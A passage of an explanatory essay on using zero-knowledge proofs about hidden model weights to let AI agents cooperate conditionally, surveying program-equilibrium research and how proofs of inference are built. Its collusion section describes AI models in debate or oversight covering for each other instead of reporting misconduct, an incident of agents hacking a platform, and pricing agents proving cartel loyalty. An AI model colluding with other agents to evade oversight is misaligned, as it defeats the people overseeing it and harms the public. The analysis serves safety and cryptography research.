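# Zero-knowledge proofs about model weights as a basis for conditional cooperation between AI agents

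## Conditional cooperation between programs, and the obstacle of secret weights

A neural network computes its answers using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large language model has billions of them, and the companies that build the strongest models keep them secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a model's owner convince an outsider of a fact about the model, such as that it gave a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing the weights. These cryptographic proofs date from the 1980s but have only recently been applied to large language models.

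AI agents buy, negotiate or share data on behalf of a person or a company. Two agents often do well if both cooperate, but each may do better still if only the other cooperates. If each had proof that the other would return its cooperation, both could cooperate safely. Game theorists have known since the 1980s how computer programs can do this when they can read each other's code. Agents with secret weights can't read each other this way, but zero-knowledge proofs might let them prove how they would act without revealing their weights.

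### Programs that read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs for an agent and its counterpart (the other agent), with the agent's payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

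With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the counterpart does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the player's move. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave the example of two programmers who each let a program decide whether to open their private disk space to common use. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

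Tennenholtz showed that mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets at least 1, the most it can secure against a counterpart trying to punish it. For example, there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. Letting programs read each other's code makes mutual cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it over the other equilibria.

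### Identical code, simulation and proof

Every program that sustains cooperation in this way cooperates if it has a specified assurance about its counterpart and defects otherwise. Researchers have worked out three main kinds of assurance.

The oldest approach is to check for identical code. Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the counterpart's code exactly matches its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that adding one comment, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Players therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand.

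A program can instead decide based on its counterpart's behavior, by running the counterpart's code with its own code as the input and copying the resulting move. Two such programs playing each other would run simulations forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program now called the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates and copies. If ε = 0.1 and two of these programs meet, each call has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so the chain runs for about nine further calls on average. The last call returns "cooperate" and every earlier one copies it. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that always defects gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, whereas cooperating would have given it 3.

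The value of ε matters more than this example suggests. Against a counterpart that cooperates with probability q, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the counterpart's average payoff is 1 − q + 4c − qc. The counterpart does best by always cooperating (q = 1) only if ε is at most 1/3. Above this limit, a program that occasionally defects earns slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser limit of 2/3 for a version of the game in which defecting on a cooperator pays 4.

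Of these approaches, proof search depends least on the exact text of the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

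Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each seems to wait for the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The proof system can prove from their code that if P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. By the theorem, P is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

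This FairBot searches proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, used a version that only searches proofs of up to k characters, and showed that it still cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

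Oesterheld proved that an ε-grounded program, which simulates its opponent, cooperates with a proof-searching program, while CliqueBot defects against both.

All three methods need the counterpart's source code, whether to compare it, run it, or reason about it. Weaker evidence is easier to fake. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which some entries only checked the rival program for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained those words but defected.

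### Why neural networks resist all three

In theory, a neural network fits the program game well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, software and company bylaws among the things that can serve as a player's program. In practice, a counterpart runs into problems when it tries to use the weights.

Checking for identical code supports cooperation only between copies of one model. Two companies will never arrive at the same weights independently, and many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in one layer of a network, together with their connections, changes the file but leaves every answer the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise this non-uniqueness in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They also object that weights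 are long, unstructured lists of numbers, and that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning.

This problem is worst for proof search. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A proof-searching program would then defect against such a network even if the network was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues likewise note that an agent made of tangled code gains nothing from good conduct unless the other side can verify it. Better tools for understanding networks could ease the problem, but Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that at present even the engineers who build a system often cannot follow its reasoning except by reading the text it produces along the way.

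Simulation is the exception, since an agent can run a network without understanding it, which Cooper and colleagues count among simulation's advantages. But simulation requires a copy of the weights, and with ε = 0.1 it takes about ten runs per decision, each a full pass through a large model. That much computation might be acceptable, so the main obstacle is that the owner will not hand over the weights.

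Owners have several reasons to refuse to disclose their models' weights. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model or sell access to it without paying for the training. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. A counterpart with the weights could rehearse a negotiation thousands of times and then open with whichever offer had extracted the most. When Filan brought up stock trading, much of which computer programs already do, Oesterheld replied that traders do not want competitors to know how their programs work, because one trader's gain is roughly another's loss. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the players' interests partly coincide, so disclosure can be worthwhile. But an agent uses the same weights in all its dealings, so disclosing them for one exposes it in the others.

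One way around the problem is to have the network write a program that acts in its place. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write short programs, which the players exchanged and revised between rounds. Lin and colleagues similarly use a language model that reads the counterpart's code and improves its own in response. This approach works for decisions that a short, readable program can make alone, but it doesn't help when the network itself must act, as when an agent drafts a contract or decides what to do with a customer's data.

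The other way is selective transparency, which means disclosing a chosen, verifiable fact about a model while keeping the rest secret. This assumes that a counterpart needs to know much less than the whole program, a situation Duclaux and colleagues call partial transparency. It also requires a way to verify a fact about secret weights.

### Weight commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The technique has two parts. First, the owner publishes a weight commitment, a short string computed from a model's weights. The commitment is binding, meaning the owner cannot later claim it was made from different weights, and hiding, meaning nobody else can learn the weights from it.

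Proving a model's output does not automatically hide its weights. In *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, each proof reveals parts of the computation at positions the verifier queries. Every proof reopens the same weights, so a company that used the system to serve a secret model would gradually reveal that model. The current system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public, and a hiding weight commitment is among the planned additions.

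The second part is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover who knows a secret convince a verifier who does not know it that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition, which starts from a relation between a public input x and a private witness w that a computer can check quickly. The prover shows that it holds some w that satisfies the relation for x. For a model, x might consist of the weight commitment, a question and an answer, and w would be the weights. The relation holds if the weights match the commitment and produce that answer to that question. A proof for this relation is called a proof of inference.

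A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties. One is completeness, which means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.

Soundness protects the verifier by giving a cheating prover only a negligible chance, called the soundness error, of getting a false statement accepted. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about how a language model was trained, soundness means that the trainer cannot swap in other weights, misstate the model's design, or claim a test result that the committed weights do not reach. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even a crude proof would deter some cheating. If a defector's false proof passed with probability s and the counterpart defected whenever it failed, the defector would average 1 + 4s, which is below the 3 from mutual cooperation for any s under one half.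 But if a prover can retry in private until a forgery passes, a proof with a sizeable soundness error gives no protection, so cryptographers aim for error rates too small to exploit.

Zero knowledge protects the prover. Its definition requires a simulator (unrelated to the simulation of one program by another), which is an efficient procedure that sees only the public statement and produces a record that no efficient test can distinguish from a real exchange between prover and verifier. Since anyone could produce such a record without the secret, the verifier learns nothing about the secret from the real exchange. The guarantee covers only the proof, so if the public statement includes the model's answer, the verifier learns the answer and whatever follows from it.

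Many modern zero-knowledge proof systems replace the exchange between prover and verifier with a single string that anyone can check, so an agent could attach a proof to an ordinary message.

### The argument in seven premises

Together, these pieces suggest a program game without source code. Each agent's owner publishes a commitment to its weights. Each agent then sends the other a proof about the committed weights, and cooperates only if the proof it receives gives the right assurance. If this works, two agents with secret weights can each get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. This conclusion depends on all seven of the following premises.

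1. Partial knowledge of the counterpart is enough. CliqueBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and proof search all take the counterpart's whole program as input, whereas a proof supplies one fact about it.

2. A proof can tie an output to fixed hidden weights. Otherwise an owner could prepare a friendly model for the proof after learning what the counterpart wanted to see.

3. Some provable statement implies reciprocation. That certain weights returned "cooperate" on one input is a fact about one run. The agent needs to know that the counterpart will cooperate with it, now, and that this depends on its own cooperation.

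4. The proven model is the one that acts. The proven model is the model that a proof is about, and the acting agent is the system that makes the move. An owner could prove something admirable about one network and let another make the decision.

5. The proof reveals only what is meant. A counterpart can learn from the statement itself, from the circumstances in which the proof arrives, and perhaps from a refusal to provide one.

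6. Each side can condition on the other's proof without regress or a losing first move. If both wait for the other's proof, nothing happens. If one side cooperates first, the counterpart can take 5 and leave it with 0.

7. The cost is below the gain. Under the standard payoffs, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each side, so making one proof and checking another must cost each of them less than that.

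## How much one agent must know about the other

The first premise is that an agent can cooperate safely while knowing only part of its counterpart's program. Since 2022, researchers have studied partial access to a counterpart's code. Their results suggest that an agent needs to know very little, as long as what it knows concerns how the counterpart will treat it.

### Beliefs in place of source code

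Duclaux and colleagues give each agent a belief about its counterpart's program instead of the code itself. The belief assigns a probability to each program the counterpart might have submitted, and a function called a transparency map determines which belief the agent receives for each program. At one extreme, the map puts all the probability on the true program, which gives the ordinary program game. At the other, it produces the same belief whatever the counterpart submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. An agent that has queried the counterpart's model a few hundred times, or that knows only which company built it, is somewhere in between.

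Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium under every transparency map, but cooperation is harder to sustain. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that makes a different move but leaves the counterpart's belief unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the game's pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomizes between programs) have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection, because a cooperating player could submit a lookalike program that defects and get 5 instead of 3.

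If an agent tests its counterpart from outside on a fixed set of questions, the counterpart can answer those well and behave however it likes everywhere else. Testing deters defection only if the counterpart can't tell the real interaction from a test.

To measure how much transparency cooperation requires, Duclaux and colleagues ran a Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1) among eight short programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and the length-limited version of FairBot. Each program received an imprecise belief about its counterpart, which gave more weight to programs resembling the true one. In one version, programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most opponents, and in the other, if a few edits turned one's code into the other's.

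The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.5 the belief removes 1.5 bits on average. Each program also had a caution level α. It computed whether it would cooperate with each possible counterpart, and cooperated if the ones it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α.

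The researchers computed the equilibria for each combination of t and α. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, a process called replicator dynamics. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief based on similar moves | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
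| Belief based on similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. The change is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and beliefs based on moves, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, and every population cooperates at t = 0.48. About 1.4 of the 3 bits were enough for programs that required 80 percent confidence, while programs that required certainty needed enough information to identify the other program exactly.

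These numbers depend on the eight programs, which are tiny compared with a language model. They also assume an answer to an unsolved question in logic about how long certain proofs must be, which determines how FairBot plays against two of the other programs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

At every t above zero, each of the eight programs led to a distinct belief, so no deviation was strictly undetectable. Cooperation still failed below the threshold, because evidence about the counterpart doesn't help if it is too weak to change any agent's move.

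### What a property proof adds

The transparency level counts bits about which program the counterpart is, and most of those bits are irrelevant to an agent deciding whether to cooperate. A property proof can aim at the relevant ones. If the counterpart proves that its model has some property φ, the agent can rule out every program that lacks φ and scale up the probabilities of the rest. (Some properties are much easier to prove than others.)

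This example applies the model to the standard payoffs and an invented population. Suppose 30 percent of counterparts are reciprocators, which cooperate with an agent if and only if it will cooperate with them, while 20 percent always cooperate and 50 percent always defect. Suppose also that reciprocators can tell which kind of agent they face, for instance because the agent supplies its own proof.

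| What the counterpart has proved | Reciprocators | Unconditional cooperators | Defectors | Agent earns by cooperating | Agent earns by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| It cooperates with cooperators | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3 | 2.6 |
| It defects against defectors | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 1.125 | 1 |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

Without a proof, the agent does better by defecting. Any of the three proofs makes cooperation the better choice, though the one in the third row does so only barely. Cooperation is worth 2 more than defection against a reciprocator, 2 less against an unconditional cooperator, and 1 less against a defector. The agent should therefore cooperate when 2r is greater than 2u + d, where r, u and d are the shares of reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors.

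A proof that the counterpart cooperates with cooperators is therefore not always enough to make cooperation the better choice. If the first two shares are swapped, so that 20 percent are reciprocators and 30 percent cooperate unconditionally, this proof still rules out every defector. But the agent now earns 3.4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, because most of the remaining counterparts cooperate unconditionally. A proof that the counterpart also defects against defectors leaves only reciprocators, so the original mix of the population no longer matters.

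The example treats the population as fixed, but owners choose their programs knowing the rules. Suppose two agents each cooperate exactly when they receive a proof of φ. This is an equilibrium only if every available program that satisfies φ cooperates on receiving such a proof. If one of them defects instead, an owner can submit it, prove φ honestly and get the payoff of 5. The property φ need not specify anything else about the model, such as its skills, its training or how it behaves with other people.

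A probabilistic guarantee can also work. If φ ensures only that a model cooperates at least 90 percent of the time in this situation, both owners will pick models that defect the permitted 10 percent of the time. Each then averages 2.89, still far better than 1.

### Cooperation based on a single number

An agent can base its cooperation on even less than a description of the counterpart's behavior. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see only one number, which measures how different their two policies are. Each player submits a policy that turns this number into a move.

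They proved that a single number, which need only be 0 or 1, can sustain every outcome that full access to the code can sustain. The construction starts with a pair of policies that would produce the desired outcome. The number is 0 if both players submit their policies from this pair and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in that outcome when it sees 0 and punishes the other player when it sees 1. This is essentially CliqueBot, except that somebody outside the game compares the programs. A proof gives an agent the same kind of one-bit signal, since the verifier either accepts it or doesn't.

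That construction tailors the number to one outcome. With a more natural measure of difference, whether cooperation holds depends on the details. Suppose each policy cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

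Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − x to defect slightly more often. The gap grows to x, so this player cooperates with probability 1 − 2x and the counterpart with probability 1 − x. With the payoffs Oesterheld and colleagues use, where a player gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, the player gains 2x from its own defections and loses 3x from the counterpart's. Its average payoff is 3 − x, so the change leaves it worse off.

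With the standard payoffs, where defecting on a cooperator earns 5, lowering the threshold does pay. A player who lowers it from 1 to 1 − x averages 3 + x − 2x², which reaches 3.125 at a threshold of 3/4, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Counting the gap between the thresholds twice restores the equilibrium, because the same player then averages 3 − 6x² for small x. The signal therefore has to react strongly enough to a small shift toward defection. A proof of a sharply defined property works well for this, since a model that loses the property can no longer produce the proof.

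The same researchers trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, they ended up at or near mutual defection. The researchers then tried first training each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. These networks cooperated almost fully at first, but lost part of that cooperation once they trained against each other. Of 28 such runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

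### Whether learned agents use what they know

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar barrier with much simpler agents. Each player chooses one parameter. A player's probability of cooperating rises with both players' parameters, and a number γ sets how much the counterpart's parameter counts relative to the player's own. Both players then adjust their parameters in small, selfish steps.

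With the standard payoffs, players who start at even odds move toward cooperation if γ is above 3/7 and toward defection if it is below. Even above 3/7, a player may still have a reason to defect. At γ = 0.7, a player facing full cooperation can gain about 1 by cooperating less, while at γ = 1.5 it can't gain anything. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, they reached cooperation reliably only if they started above the threshold. These results assume full access to the counterpart's parameters, and Todorov and colleagues list certifiable properties among topics for future work.

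Language models can at least read short programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was 88 percent accurate with the strategies' names hidden and 84 percent accurate with every name in the code scrambled. Models have improved since then, but an agent that misjudges one program in eight has much weaker assurance than a proof would give it.

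The models used this ability less than one might expect. In matches where they could rewrite their programs between rounds, the programs inspected the rival's code much less after the first round. Instead, the models mostly adapted between rounds. A separate model acting as judge classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as independent of what the rival had last submitted. Open code also did not always favor cooperation. In simulated competition on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of agents instructed to deceive.

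Models rarely cooperate in a one-off game without some such arrangement. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four games of this kind, with instructions to maximize their own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.072. None of the remedies the researchers tried involved inspecting the counterpart's program, but some of them changed what the agents knew or could rely on:

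| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the counterpart's past partners' records too | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with only the counterpart's own record | 0.321 |
| Repeated play with the same counterpart | 0.587 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.695 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on the moves | 0.801 |

The mediator most closely resembles a conditional policy, since it acts on a published plan that depends on who else has delegated. The two reputation results warn against adding more proofs as a precaution, because agents that saw more of the counterpart's history cooperated less. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra information may become clutter, and that agents do better when they can easily see what an arrangement changes.

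In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of partial knowledge. They told nine language models how similar their counterpart was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent, switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent but never at 100 percent.

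Kundu and colleagues model this behavior with b, the probability that the counterpart will make the same change of strategy as the agent. Under the standard payoffs, an agent that shifts slightly toward defection gains 2 per unit of shift if the counterpart doesn't change and loses 1 if it makes the same shift. The average gain is 2(1 − b) − b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 2/3. This reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, which some decision theorists reject. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the counterpart as a separate decision-maker and so defaulted to defection. A conditional policy based on proofs avoids the dispute, because an owner who submits a defecting model can't produce the proof, so the counterpart defects.

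The models were much less careful about where the score came from. When the prompt described it as agreement on random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted it, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time at a score of 100 percent. Models also tended to overrate their similarity to others. On a hard exam of expert knowledge, they almost always defected when the score was based on how often their answers agreed, and the average payoff was 1.02 on a scale from 1 (mutual defection) to 2 (mutual cooperation). When the models rated the similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62.

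Partial or even meaningless information was therefore enough to get most of these models to cooperate. A proof would stop a counterpart from inventing a score, though an agent could still cooperate because of a score that is true but irrelevant, such as one based on a valid proof that two models gave the same answers to a personality test.

### The same knowledge supports collusion

Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation because several proposals for keeping AI systems safe set models against each other. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, and in oversight, one model checks another's work and reports misconduct. If each model gains by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means covering for each other. In that situation, the experiments with eight programs show that agents who know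 enough about one another end up colluding. The researchers point to the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

Proofs about weights would help colluders as much as anyone else. Two sellers' pricing agents could each prove that it will keep prices high as long as the other does, so members of a cartel would have much less reason to worry about cheating. Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer.

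Some replies to this work better for agents that collude against their owners than for owners who collude against the public. Making a proof about a model requires its weights, which the owner has and the agent normally doesn't, so an operator who runs both sides of a debate can refuse to make such proofs. The theorem about undetectable deviations supports this approach, because two models have no stable way to cover for each other if a model that reports looks exactly like one that stays silent. But copies of the same model may not need a proof, since the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments readily cooperated on a bare claim of similarity. Refusing proofs therefore mainly prevents collusion between models that have little other evidence about each other.

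Owners who want to fix prices will willingly make the proofs. But a proof needs a precise statement of what it proves, so a cartel that relied on proofs would have to write its agreement down. A regulator could read that statement, but only with a legal right to see messages that the parties would prefer to keep private.

The proven property could also protect outsiders. A model's owner might prove that the model reciprocates and also that it refuses to coordinate prices or hide a counterpart's misconduct. Colluding agents have no reason to ask each other for the second proof, so a marketplace or regulator would have to demand it from every participant.

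## What a proof of inference states and how it is made

The second premise is that a proof can tie an output to fixed hidden weights. Proof systems can now do this for a model with 400 billion weights, but the result's value depends on the exact statement proved and on every step of the proof.

### The inference statement

A proof of inference involves a weight commitment C, an input x, an output y and a function F. The function is the fixed recipe, made up of the model's architecture and its rounding rules, that turns weights and an input into an output. The prover shows that:

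*There exist weights W and a random string s such that Commit(W, s) = C and F(W, x) = y.*

C, F, x and y are public. The weights, the random string and every number the model computes between x and y stay secret. The random string makes the commitment hiding. Without it, anyone who suspected that the owner was running a particular public model could commit to that model and compare the result with C. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, x could be a description of the game and y the word "cooperate".

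Taken literally, this statement is almost trivial. A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so a huge number of weight files share any given commitment, and some of them probably answer "cooperate", though nobody can find them. Cryptographers therefore require a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who produces an accepted proof must hold suitable weights. In the formal definition, an efficient procedure could extract the weights from a successful prover by watching its computations or rerunning it, which a real verifier can't do. Since the commitment is binding, the weights that produced y are the only ones the owner can ever use with C.

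The definition in *Sable* closes several loopholes that a loosely worded statement would leave for a cheating owner. The verifier must have the whole input, including any instructions that the owner put before the counterpart's message. Otherwise an owner could secretly tell the model to answer "cooperate". The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without that rule, the beginning of any valid reply would also count as valid, and an owner could cut "cooperate only if paid first" down to "cooperate".

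Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they often choose each token at random according to its probability. Owners could therefore rerun a model until it produced a reply they wanted. In *Sable*, the verifier prevents this by sending a random number, called a nonce, which determines all the random choices. Owners could still refuse to answer until they received a favorable nonce, so a verifier should count refusals.

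Many companies don't want to publish the instructions they give a model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the owner commits to these instructions along with the weights. The proof then shows, without revealing the instructions, that the model followed them.

| | Basic statement | Song's version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and intermediate numbers | Secret | Secret |
| Architecture | Public | Secret, apart from rough dimensions |
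| Owner's instructions | Public | Secret, but fixed by the commitment |
| Model's private reasoning | Public | Secret |
| Counterpart's message and final reply | Public | Public |

*Jolt Atlas* (2026), which presents another proof system, also counts the architecture among the things that such proofs can hide.

Song's version suits customers better than players of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The verifier checks only a random sample of the computation, and under the default settings a proof can pass even if just under half of the generated tokens break the committed rule. A provider that serves a cheaper model to save money gets caught because nearly all of its computation is wrong. But in a twenty-token reply, an owner could change only the token that contains the move, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

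The statement also doesn't include when the owner made the commitment. Committing to a 400-billion-weight model takes about 39 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) with a recent system. An owner could therefore commit to a hundred variants of its model in under three days and then present whichever one suited the counterpart. To prevent this, the counterpart should accept only one commitment per agent, which the owner must have published before the counterpart chose its question.

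A public registry could enforce both rules. If a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check the entry. If the weights are secret, the registry can establish when the commitment was made but not which weights it covers. An owner could register a model that answers "cooperate" to everything and then give valid proofs of inference about it. Those proofs would satisfy the second premise, but the counterpart would learn nothing from them about whether the owner's real agent reciprocates.

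### Committing to the weights

FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic, proves statements like this about Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic's security researchers built the prototype with cryptographers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. It is meant to let a model provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

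FlashProve produces a proof called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for zero-knowledge, and a SNARK is a single message that is typically far smaller than the computation it concerns. Checking it typically takes much less work than rerunning the computation. FlashProve and *Sable* appeared at about the same time and use many of the same building blocks.

The owner first commits to the weights with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string so that nobody can find two inputs with the same string. The owner splits the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To reveal one piece out of a million, the owner sends that piece and about 20 hashes, and anyone can check that they lead to the same final string.

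With a plain Merkle tree, a cheater could change one weight in a billion and probably escape a spot check. To prevent this, the owner first encodes each list of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which makes each weight affect nearly every entry of a longer list. For example, the list (3, 5) becomes the line 3 + 5x, whose values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. The list (3, 6) gives 3, 9, 15 and 21, which matches only at x = 0.

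If the code doubles the length of a list, the encodings of two different lists generally differ in more than half their places. Checking one random place therefore has a better than even chance of exposing a substitute list. Cheaters can do a little better with strings that don't properly encode any list, and the full security analysis accounts for this. In *Sable*, the verifier checks 153 random places.

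### Replacing the model with integers

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A single rounding difference can change which token the model picks, which can change the rest of its output.

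To prove inference, engineers build an integer version of the model, in which every rounding follows an exact rule. FlashProve starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight, so each weight is stored as one of 16 codes. The integer version can give different answers from the model a company serves, so a proof about one doesn't automatically cover the other.

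The prover then runs the integer model and records all the intermediate numbers, which together form the trace. The reply is already known, so one pass over the input and the reply is enough. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, the prover in *Sable* has to commit to a trace of about 600 billion numbers. It handles one layer at a time because no GPU could hold the whole trace.

All arithmetic in the proof is modulo a prime p, so numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach p, like hours on a clock. This makes the proof efficient but creates a way to cheat. Suppose the prover has to divide a number by 2^24 and round down. The verifier could check that the number minus 2^24 times the claimed answer leaves a remainder between 0 and 2^24 − 1. In *Sable*, p is 2,130,706,433, which is 127 × 2^24 + 1. If a cheating prover adds 127 to the correct answer, the remainder goes up by only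 1 after wrapping around, so the false answer can pass. The verifier must therefore also check that the answer itself lies within the expected range.

The risk of numbers wrapping around depends on the size of the prime p. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which leaves more room than Sable's 31-bit prime, and older systems used primes so large that no number in a language model would wrap around. Small primes make the prover faster, but the designers must work out a safe range for every operation.

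### Checking matrix products

Most of the computation in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product with about 3n² multiplications.

Suppose a layer multiplies an input matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a weight matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a cheating prover claims that the last number is 51. The verifier picks two random numbers, for example 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns.

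| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| B times (2, 3) | (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38) |
| A times (28, 38) | (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236) |
| True product times (2, 3) | (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236) |
| Claimed product times (2, 3) | (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239) |

The last two results differ, so the verifier rejects the claim. This false product would pass only if the second random number were 0. If each random number is equally likely to be any value from 0 to p − 1, any false product passes with probability at most 1/p.

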